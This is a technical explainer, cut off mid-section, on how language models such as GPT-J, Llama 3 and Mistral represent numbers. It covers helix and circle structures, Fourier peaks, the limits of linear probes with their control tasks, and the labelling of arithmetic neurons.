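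A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix. To test whether it does, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state and measures the effect on its output. For example, they could run the model on 61 + 45, replace its vector for 61 with the helix formula's vector for 27, and measure how much the model's logit (raw score) for 72 increases. They averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts.

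They compared the helix with four alternatives: the real vector for the substituted number, that vector reduced to its first nine principal components, the circles without the straight line, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the average increase at the best layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial | Circles only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 6.83 |
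| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 6.52 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 4.85 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 4.34 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real vector, compared with 74% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a demanding baseline because no other nine-dimensional summary preserves more of the variation between the vectors, yet the helix preserves more of what matters for addition. Removing the helix's directions from the model's vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

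PCA does better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Even the polynomial does as well as the helix on division. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the helix for addition, but that its number vectors may contain other structure that these tasks need. So the helix does not fully describe how the model represents numbers, whether or not it is a single feature.

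The circles also differ in importance. When the researchers allowed only one circle in Pythia-6.9B, the circle of 100 worked best. The best pair added the circle of 10, and the best three added the circle of 5. Removing the straight line from the full helix makes little difference in GPT-J, but this doesn't show that the model ignores size, because the circle of 100 can partly replace the line.

Representations of other quantities have similar shapes. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B represents a count of characters, which it needs to break lines. The average vectors for counts from 20 to 150 follow a helix-like curve, and an idealized helix explains 69% of the variance across individual vectors. Training the model on the task raised this only to 73%, leaving 27% of the variance unexplained by the helix.

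### Is the formula too flexible?

A formula with nine adjustable directions might fit almost any set of vectors. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers and refitted the helix. Patching in the shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the model's answers, so the formula works only when it matches the real order of the numbers.

They also tested numbers left out of the fit. In one test, they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%. These predictions still worked better than PCA. In another, they fitted only the circle with period 100, using the numbers that don't end in 3, and then projected the model's vectors for 3, 13, 23, ..., 93 onto it. These landed roughly where they should, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95.

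The two controls are strong evidence against overfitting, but weaker evidence that each small circle is a single feature. Leaving out the numbers ending in 3 tested only the circle of 100, where each missing number has close neighbours on both sides. The random split did test the small circles, but when 43 is left out, the fit has usually still included most of the other numbers ending in 3. A model with a separate detector for each last digit could therefore pass this test too.

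### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a definition. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is latitude and longitude.
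- **Mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and in one group b is always zero. An example is a representation with one axis for each breed of dog, where each dog is on only one axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into a mixture with a lower-dimensional part. A circle is the simplest candidate, because its horizontal and vertical positions depend on each other and it spans both dimensions.

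Real data rarely meets these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one part reveals about the other, so a low score means that the parts are close to independent. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that we can place close to zero along a single axis, where "close" means within a tenth of the typical distance from zero. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. (The name of the separability index is therefore misleading, because a higher score means that the feature is less separable.)

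The last digits of numbers show how the mixture index works. If each digit has its own axis and all digits are equally common, 90% of numbers have a value of zero on the axis for 7, so the index is 0.9. If the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, no narrow band contains more than three of them, so the index is 0.3.

### Weekdays and months

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse-autoencoder directions that point in similar ways and calculated the two scores for planes within each group. In one GPT-2 group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. The plane showing this circle had a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits. They ranked 1,000 groups by a combination of both scores. Days of the week came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining the scores put months 105th, so the scores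 help find candidates but don't sharply distinguish one feature from several.

The main principal components also show the days in calendar order. Seven equally strong features at right angles would not explain this order, because they would vary equally in every direction of the space they span.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the model's point on the circle to the position of another day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried points across the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but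 it got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can have an irreducible feature without being able to use it for the obvious task.

The weekday circle is also continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" falls on the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side. Seven separate weekday detectors would not by themselves imply these intermediate positions.

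### Applying the definition to the helix

The helix's circles are not independent. A number's position on the circle of 10 gives its last digit, which determines its position on the circle of 5 and whether it is even. If the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, the circles of 10 and 5 share log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information. A number's position on the circle of 100 identifies the number, so it determines the position on every other circle. Dividing the circles into two groups therefore can't make the helix separable.

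If the circles of 5 and 2 were the only ones, they would be independent and, by this definition, two features. Each remainder modulo 5 occurs equally often among even and odd numbers, so a number's position on one circle gives no information about its position on the other. Adding the circle of 10 would link them, because a number's remainder modulo 10 determines its remainders modulo 5 and 2.

The mixture index gives a less clear result. Every number has a position on every circle, so the circles are always active together. However, the circle of 2 is an axis with one position for even numbers and another for odd. Shifting it so that even numbers are at zero puts half of all numbers there, and the index is then at least 0.5. That is close to the 0.475 for weekdays, which Engels and colleagues treat as a good candidate for an irreducible feature.

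The definition therefore supports treating the helix as one feature, but for a weak reason. All the circles depend on the same number, so they would be statistically dependent even if the model computed them separately and used them for different purposes. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't involve interventions. The result also depends on which numbers are common. People favour round numbers, so in real text a multiple of 5 is probably more likely to be even than other numbers are. The circles with periods 5 and 2 would then no longer be independent, even though the model hadn't changed.

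One variable can produce several circles, so counting circles doesn't show whether the helix is one feature or several. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) studies word embeddings for items arranged in a cycle. It proves that if the relevant word statistics depend only on the distance between two items, the main directions of the embeddings are waves that come in pairs of equal size, and each pair forms a circle. For the last digit of a number, this could give circles with periods 10, 5, 3⅓ and 2.5, plus an axis with period 2, all from one variable.

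The answer may also depend on the layer. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds the same type of wave-based representation in different models. In the middle layers, a small set of features contains all the information about a number, while in the first and last layers that information is spread across most features.

### Ten detectors or one circle?

A circle doesn't rule out ten separate detectors, one for each digit. If the detectors are equally strong and point at right angles to each other, there is a plane in which their projections form a perfect ring from 0 to 9. Other planes show the digits in a ring in any other order.

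The patching results don't rule out separate digit detectors either. Suppose the model had ten such detectors and we kept only the average of their activity and the parts with periods 2, 5 and 10. The detector for the correct digit would keep 60% of its strength, and no other detector would exceed about 22%. The helix could therefore restore much of the model's behaviour even if the model used ten detectors.

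The Fourier spectrum is more informative because the two accounts predict different peaks. A detector for one last digit, like the earlier unit that fires on numbers ending in 7, has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. If ten such detectors are at right angles, their powers add, so together they have the same flat pattern. A single circle of 10 has power only at period 10. The table gives the power at each period, relative to the strongest, for both accounts and two intermediate possibilities.

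| Period | Ten separate detectors | Ten detectors with overlapping neighbours | One circle of 10 | Separate detectors modulo 2 and modulo 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3⅓ | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These figures exclude mirror-image frequencies. Including them would double the power at every period except 2, whose frequency is its own mirror image. Ten separate detectors would then appear to have half as much power at period 2 as at the other periods.

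In the column with overlapping neighbours, the directions for adjacent digits such as 6 and 7 are 60 degrees apart, and all other pairs at right angles. This kind of overlap shifts power towards the longer periods, so there is a continuous range between ten detectors and one circle.

The observed spectra fit neither a single circle of period 10 nor ten separate digit detectors. A single circle can't explain the other peaks in any of the models. Ten separate detectors should produce a peak at period 3⅓ as high as the one at 2.5, but Zhou and colleagues list only 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 for the embeddings of GPT-2-XL. Smooth overlap between neighbouring digits doesn't explain the missing peak, because it should make the peak at 3⅓ higher than the ones at 2.5 and 2. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark report peaks at only 2, 5 and 10. The period-10 circle there is larger than the period-5 circle, whereas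 ten equal detectors would make them the same size.

Multiplication gave a different result. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to multiply, the waves that stood out had periods near 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, the five periods that separate detectors would produce. This makes something closer to ten detectors more plausible for that task. But the waves were in the layers' scores for possible answers, not in the vectors for the input numbers, and the five peaks would also have to be about equally high to indicate separate detectors.

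Adding up the power at all these periods can't distinguish the accounts. Fu and colleagues measure a model's power at period 10 by summing every frequency that repeats after ten numbers, which includes all five rows of the table, so even a model that encoded only whether a number is odd or even would score above zero. They also show that a model can have the peaks even when a linear classifier can't read the remainders.

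### Ending in 7 as a combination of two rules

Because 10 = 2 × 5, a number's last digit gives the same information as its remainders when divided by 2 and by 5. For example, a number ends in 7 exactly when it is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A model with a separate detector for each of these two facts doesn't also need a feature for numbers ending in 7. If each detector outputs 1 when its fact is true and 0 otherwise, their sum is 2 for numbers ending in 7 and at most 1 for all others, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups.

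Separate detectors modulo 2 and modulo 5 produce peaks at periods 2, 2.5 and 5, but none at 10 or 3⅓. Adding a circular feature with period 10 gives exactly the four peaks in the GPT-2-XL embeddings. Other combinations could produce the same spectrum, but this one explains why there is no peak at 3⅓, and ten equal detectors do not.

The missing peaks, at periods 10 and 3⅓, can appear when a model combines a number's parity with its remainder mod 5. Flipping the sign of a period-2.5 wave at every odd number gives a period-10 wave, because cos(πn) × cos(2πn/2.5) = cos(2πn/10) for whole numbers. Doing the same to a period-5 wave gives period 3⅓. A threshold that picks out numbers ending in 7 combines the waves in both ways, so its output has all five peaks even if its inputs had only three.

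There is some direct evidence that models treat odd and even numbers as a distinction in its own right. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-2 wave in the layers' outputs, 99.6% of the model's answers were correctly odd or even. In Gould and colleagues' model, the neuron that mattered most for finding the next number fired on all odd numbers, and fired only slightly more on those ending in 1. Fu and colleagues found that the useful remainders correspond to the factors of the base. Models trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 15 learned them modulo 3, 5 and 15.

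The ten features that Gould and colleagues found may partly reflect their method. Engels and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with ten directions on points from a single circle, which is one two-dimensional feature. The directions spread out around the circle, and only some of them were active for each point. Gould and colleagues checked their features against a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the last digit from the vectors. The probe's directions were similar to those of the features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. But a probe that has to distinguish ten digits has ten directions by design, and it would also succeed if the model represented only the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5.

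The angles between the ten features would better show whether they form one circle or are separate detectors. If they lie on a single circle of period 10, the directions for neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, and those for digits five apart, such as 2 and 7, point in opposite directions. Separate detectors would have cosine similarities near zero for every pair.

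A variation on Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffling test could also separate the two accounts. They shuffled all the numbers, which breaks up groups that share a last digit. One could instead swap whole groups, for example by exchanging each number that ends in 3 with the corresponding number that ends in 8, and refit only the small circles. Most new orders would fit much worse if the model has a real circle of 10, but would fit the last-digit part of the vectors just as well as the old order if it has ten equally strong detectors at right angles, because every pair of digits would then be equally far apart.

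## Does a peak in the Fourier spectrum show that a model has sorted numbers by remainder?

A peak at period 10 shows that something in a model's number vectors repeats every ten numbers, but not that the numbers ending in 7, for example, are close enough together to be told apart from the rest. Fu and colleagues checked how often the two occur together, and found peaks in nearly every model but numbers sorted by remainder in only some.

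The Fourier spectra of number embeddings had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, two older collections of word embeddings. The raw counts of how often each number occurs in text have peaks at the same periods.

For a controlled comparison, they trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of text. A token is a chunk of text that a model handles as one unit, and here every number from 0 to 999 was a single token. One model was a transformer. Two others were recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running memory: a recent design called Gated DeltaNet and an older one, the LSTM. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict each number's last digit from its embedding, and tested it on numbers left out of its training. They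 scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses. With T equally common remainders,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100%. The transformer scored 85, which means that the probe got about 87% of last digits right. Gated DeltaNet scored 78. The LSTM was at chance, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

The models were not perfectly matched. The LSTM had 232 million parameters and the transformer had 320 million. The researchers trained the LSTM with AdamW, a standard method for updating weights, whereas the transformer scored 85 with a newer method, Muon. But the transformer still scored 72 with AdamW, and changing the LSTM's depth from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

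### Between-class and within-class scatter

Suppose we sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit. The between-class scatter is the average squared distance from each group's mean to the overall mean. The within-class scatter is the average squared distance from each number to the mean of its own group. A linear probe works well if, in some directions, the group means are far apart and each group's members are close together.

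With power defined as before, Fu and colleagues show that the total between-class scatter equals the power at the waves that repeat after T numbers, divided by N². (For T = 10, these waves have periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2.) The total within-class scatter is the remaining power, excluding frequency 0, divided by N². But the spectrum adds up power over all dimensions, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of scatter lie in the same directions.

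Their theorem has two parts:

1. If the waves that repeat after T numbers have no power, all the groups have the same mean, and no linear probe can beat guessing.
2. However much power those waves have, there are embeddings with at least that much for which the best linear probe barely beats guessing.

They summarise this by saying that a peak is necessary but not sufficient. The proof of the second part represents each number n by a single value,

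e(n) = Ar + Bm,

where r is the remainder when n is divided by T, and m is the number of complete blocks of T below n. For T = 10 and numbers up to 99, r is the last digit and m is the tens digit. Let A = 1. If B = 0.05, the numbers ending in 3 have values from 3.00 to 3.45, those ending in 4 have values from 4.00 to 4.45, and so on, so the last digits form ten separate clusters.

If B = 1, each number's value is the sum of its digits, so the hundred numbers share only 19 values, from 0 to 18. Numbers with the same value all end in different digits. For example, 9, 18, 27 and so on up to 90 all have the value 9. A classifier has to give the same answer for all of them, so it can be right about only one number per value, or at most 19 of the 100.

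| | B = 0.05 | B = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct values | 100 | 19 |
| Best possible accuracy for the last digit | 100% | 19% |
| Between-class scatter | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.02 | 8.25 |
| Power at waves that repeat every ten numbers | 82,500 | 82,500 |

Changing B moves all ten group means by the same amount, so it doesn't change the distances between them or the power in the last row. The peak is still obvious when B = 1, with about 80 times as much power at period 10 as at the next lower frequency.

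The proof uses a larger B, above 9 in this case, which makes the example less convincing. At B = 10, e(n) equals n. The power at period 10 is the same, but it no longer stands out because a straight line has similar power at the neighbouring frequencies. With B = 1, the peak is real and the limit on accuracy is just as strict.

The example also depends on both terms lying on one line. But in a plain-language account of the paper, Fu and colleagues describe A and B as vectors on independent axes. A probe could then read the axis for A and ignore the axis for B, however large B was.

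The first part of the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose the values for 0, 2 and 4 are −1, −1 and 2, and those for 1, 3 and 5 are 1, 1 and −2. Both groups have a mean of 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet the rule "negative means even" classifies four of the six numbers correctly. Equal means do rule out perfect separation. Logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, also learns nothing when the means are equal, because its best fit gives every remainder the same probability.

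Separating numbers by remainder requires some Fourier power at the matching period, but that power may be too little to produce a visible peak. A weak wave is enough if numbers with the same remainder vary little in the wave's direction. In Llama-3-8B, a probe for remainders modulo 3 scored 99.8, although the peaks common to all the models are at periods 2, 5 and 10.

To find out what went wrong in the LSTM, the researchers calculated the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter in any direction. The ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's, so variation among numbers with the same last digit was obscuring the periodic signal. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score to 39 for last digits and from chance to 85 for odd and even.

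### What a model needs from its training text

Fu and colleagues also trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text, or with limits on which tokens it could see together. The peaks looked almost the same every time, but the probe scores varied.

| Change | Last-digit score (κ, %) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
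| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled at random | chance |

The last two rows separate the possible sources of information. Swapping replaces the numbers in a passage with a run of numbers from elsewhere, in their original order. This breaks the link between numbers and the words around them but keeps the relations between successive numbers. Resampling replaces each number independently and preserves only how often each number appears. The peaks still appear after resampling, so how often each number appears is enough to produce them, but learning to separate numbers by last digit requires information from context.

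The words near a number contribute more than the results on the swapped text might suggest. A model that never saw two numbers together still scored 45.0, presumably because some words tend to appear with numbers that have particular endings, as words about prices do with numbers ending in 9. Word2vec, an older method that learns embeddings from neighbouring words, scored 29.3 on the original text.

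The researchers then trained two of these models further to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The one pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on resampled numbers. Separable remainders could explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because resampling also removes information about size and everything else that context reveals about a number.

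### Models trained only on addition

A model can also learn to separate remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. The probes were nearly perfect for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, whether the optimizer was AdamW or Muon.

When every number in the sum was below 1,000, and so a single token, the same kind of model didn't learn this reliably. With Muon, the peaks fell at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and the probes were near chance. With AdamW, the model learned to add unseen pairs from one random start but not from another.

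The difference comes from carrying. To add 104,700 and 205,600, a model has to produce the token 310 and then the token 300. The second token is 700 + 600 with the thousand removed, which is addition modulo 1,000. These models used the same embeddings to read numbers and to score answers, so this task directly shaped the embeddings. The numbers 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. When every answer is below 1,000, there is no thousand to remove, and Fu and colleagues note that the sums are then the same modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111.

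They confirmed that tokenization matters by keeping the sums at six digits and changing only how the digits were split into tokens. Three-digit tokens produced the usual peaks and separable remainders, and six-digit tokens produced neither.

### Why a probe can find groups that aren't there

A linear probe can also mislead, because it has many weights to adjust. Suppose a model's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and we want a probe that outputs 1 for the numbers 0, 13, 37 and 50 and 0 for the other 996 numbers below 1,000. This gives 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknown weights. They have a solution as long as no embedding is a weighted sum of the others, and the same is true for any other set of numbers. Perfect accuracy on the training numbers is therefore no evidence that the model groups 0, 13, 37 and 50 together.

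Thomas Cover published the general rule in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. There are 2^N ways to divide N points into two labelled groups. If every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent, a flat boundary through the origin of a d-dimensional space can produce

C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1,

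of these divisions. When N is no larger than d, that is all of them. When N is 2d, it is exactly half. For 1,000 numbers, a boundary can therefore produce every grouping in 1,000 or more dimensions and half of them in 500, but in 100 dimensions it can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰. Reducing the embeddings to 100 dimensions before training a probe would make a perfect fit far more informative.

Fu and colleagues' models, including the LSTM, had 1,024 dimensions, so their probes could have fitted any grouping of the 1,000 numbers. The probes' scores are informative only because, in each round, the probe trained on 900 numbers and was scored on its predictions for the other 100.

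This test is hard to pass by luck. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) asked when the training points determine which side of the boundary a new point falls on. If there are no more training points than dimensions, they never do, because boundaries that fit all of them can put the new point on either side. Cover's calculation ignores any tendency for points in the same category to cluster, and a probe that reliably predicts the last digits of unseen numbers must be relying on a tendency of that kind.

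### Random groupings and other controls

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on random labels. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe got 97.2% right on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels. The difference between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the second probe's success was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

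*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for a control task memorizes the labels and guesses the most common one for unfamiliar words. A number usually has only one embedding, so if we hold it out, the training data contains no information about its random label. The control score on held-out numbers will be at chance however flexible the probe is. To measure how much a probe can memorize, we have to score it on the random labels of the training numbers.

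Random labels on the test data are still useful for catching leaks. Suppose a researcher collects a model's internal vectors for 47 in many sentences, and puts some of the vectors in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can learn to recognize 47 and memorize that it belongs with the numbers ending in 7. It would do equally well if 47 were assigned to a random group, so a test with random groups would expose the leak. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* avoids this leak by using different numbers for training and testing.

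Another option is to shuffle the embeddings among the numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, using a probe that identifies the exact number from its embedding. An ordinary classifier can't identify a number that was missing from its training data, so they built sine and cosine waves into the probe to describe all the numbers from 0 to 999. The probe identified held-out numbers almost perfectly in most of the models they tested, but got none right when they shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, so the waves alone didn't produce the result.

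The strictest control is to test for a different rule that is just as regular. Fu and colleagues' probe scored 99.9 for last digits in the smallest GPT-2, but −6.9 for remainders modulo 9, which form groups of nearly the same size. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, made a similar comparison using probes that place each digit of a number on a circle. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the figure was no more than about 20%. Part of that gap is due to length, because a number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2 and all of them have to be right. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons because they need four digits, as base 10 does.

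A rule for grouping numbers may work as a control for one model but not for another, a problem that random groups avoid. For example, in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, Fu and colleagues' probe scored 84.4 for remainders modulo 7 and 92.0 for remainders modulo 9.

### What a failed probe means

Some scores are well below chance. GPT-2 XL scored −12.8 for remainders modulo 7, which means the probe was right about 3% of the time, when guessing would have been right 14% of the time. The probe probably fails because the embeddings are organised in another way, with a held-out number's embedding resembling those of numbers one or ten away from it. Those numbers never have the same remainder modulo 7.

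*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that information may still be present when a linear probe can't recover it well. In Fu and colleagues' transformer, for example, the probe scored 85.4 for last digits but only 63.5 for remainders modulo 5. The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, so predicting the last digit first would give the right remainder for at least 87% of numbers. The direct probe was right for only 71%.

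This can happen because numbers ending in 2 and 7 have the same remainder modulo 5 but are at opposite points on a circle of period 10, and one group is even and the other odd. A linear probe can't group them using either the circle or parity. It needs the waves with periods 5 and 2.5, which have the same value for both endings, and in this model those waves must be weak compared with the scatter around them. In the eight existing pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, which ranged from 124 million parameters (GPT-2) to 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3), the score modulo 5 was at least 98.

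A probe can also fail because it assumes the wrong pattern. Kadlčík and colleagues' wave-based probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little sign of waves. The model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must represent numbers accurately in some other form.

### What a successful probe leaves open

If a linear probe predicts remainders well on held-out numbers, then numbers with the same remainder have something in common in the model. That shared structure could be a circle or a set of separate detectors, because a linear probe can read the last digit from either.

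They also don't show that the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. It splits the probe into sparse autoencoder features and compares them with the features to which the model's answer is most sensitive. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

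Levy and Geva found a similar gap between reading a number and changing it. Their probes read every digit correctly for about nine numbers in ten, but when they used the same directions to change one digit inside Llama 3 8B, the model produced exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time. About half of the results were close to it, so the directions do affect the answer. They suggest that the model may also store the number in other ways, or may have passed some of the information on before the layer they edited.

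## How are single neurons in language models labelled as remainder detectors or lists of values?

A probe reads from a model's whole internal vector, so even a successful one doesn't show what any single neuron responds to. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons one at a time in four language models and labelled them by the numbers that activate them. Some labels are remainder rules, and another, used only for division, is a short list of unrelated results.

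They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, giving it prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. They used activation patching to measure the influence of individual neurons, and for each of the four operations they kept the 200 most influential in each of 16 later layers, 3,200 in total. These are about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, but the model could still answer correctly when the researchers fixed the others at their average activations.

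### Matching a neuron to a label

The labelling works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, which gives a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other.
2. If the label being tested is about the result, multiply each activation by how strongly the neuron's output weights promote the correct answer to that prompt. If it is about one of the two input numbers, use the activation alone.
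3. Count the prompts that fit the label, and call this number k.
4. Take the k prompts with the highest values in the grid.
5. Give the neuron the label if at least 60% of those prompts fit it.
6. Repeat for every label on the menu. A neuron can receive several.

For example, 9,060 of the 90,601 addition prompts have a sum that ends in 7. A neuron counts as a detector of these sums if at least 5,436 of the 9,060 prompts that activate it most strongly have a sum ending in 7.

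The menu has five types of label:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | a number falls within an interval | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | a number leaves a given remainder | the first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | a number has certain digits in certain places | the result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | both inputs are equal | 84 − 84 |
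| Several results | the result is on a list of two to four values (division only) | the result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The remainder labels cover division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. Remainders from division by 10 and 100 count as digit patterns because they are the number's last one or two digits. The researchers left out 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neuron matched them.

This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated it on a smaller set of addition neurons in Llama 3 8B. Only 594 of those neurons received any label, but they had about 2,300 labels in total, nearly four each on average. Of these labels, 45% were digit patterns, 28% remainders, 27% ranges and 1% single results.

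To test whether the labels matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the label, and by less on other prompts. In a second test, they switched off neurons whose labels fit a single prompt. This harmed performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other labels.

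The labels therefore carry information about what the neurons do, but they aren't always exact. The researchers found that some neurons don't respond to all the prompts that fit their labels. They also found that prompts the model got wrong had more neurons with fitting labels than prompts it got right, but the neurons on the wrongly answered prompts added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

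### One wave, two labels

Lowering the 60% threshold would produce more false labels, and raising it would miss more real ones. The researchers estimated both kinds of error by hand. But the threshold is much easier to pass for some labels than for others. A neuron that ignores remainders would still score about 50% for "the result is even", because half of all results are even, but only about 8% for "the result is a multiple of 13".

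This makes it easy to give a neuron a label that doesn't describe it. Suppose a neuron's contribution to addition follows a wave of period 10 that is highest for sums ending in 7. The tenth of prompts it responds to most strongly all have sums ending in 7, so it gets the label "ends in 7" with a score of 100%. The half it responds to most strongly have sums ending in 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. Three of those five digits are odd, so it also gets the label "odd" with a score of exactly 60%, although it responds much more strongly to sums ending in 6 than to those ending in 1.

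The table compares this neuron with two others that also respond most to sums ending in 7.

| Response | Strongest last digits, in order | Score for "ends in 7" | Score for "odd" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave of period 10 | 7, then 6 and 8, then 5 and 9 | 100% | 60% |
| Wave of period 3⅓ | 7, then 0 and 4, then 1 and 3 | 100% | 60% |
| Responds to 7 and treats all other digits alike | 7 | 100% | about 56% |

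The first two neurons get the same two labels, although 7 is the only strong digit they share. The method can't distinguish them because it uses only which prompts are in the top k, not their order or anything outside the top k.

A common alternative is the AUROC, the chance that a neuron responds more strongly to a random prompt that fits a rule than to a random prompt that doesn't. A neuron whose response is unrelated to the rule scores 0.5, however common the fitting prompts are. Both waves in the table score only 0.52 for "odd", so this measure would correctly rule out that label. It would also rule out the label "even" for a neuron that responds only to sums ending in 2 or 4. That neuron scores about 62% for "even" under the matching method, enough for the label, but its AUROC is 0.7.

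*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses AUROC to search for remainder neurons in addition, and tests moduli that shouldn't matter as a check for false positives. Only modulo 10 produced more than a couple of neurons with scores of at least 0.8, or at most 0.2 (meaning the neuron follows the rule in reverse). One neuron met either threshold for odd and even sums, and one for multiples of 5. For moduli that share no factor with 10, such as 3, 7 and 9, scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Scores for 4, 6 and 8 were higher, but below 0.8 except for the odd-even neuron.

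### A remainder or a short list?

For division, a neuron's response can fit both a remainder rule and a list of values. The prompts ask for the result rounded down, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Small results are far more common than large ones. With numbers up to 300, 7,550 prompts have the result 2 and 808 have the result 7, but only 290 have the result 12.

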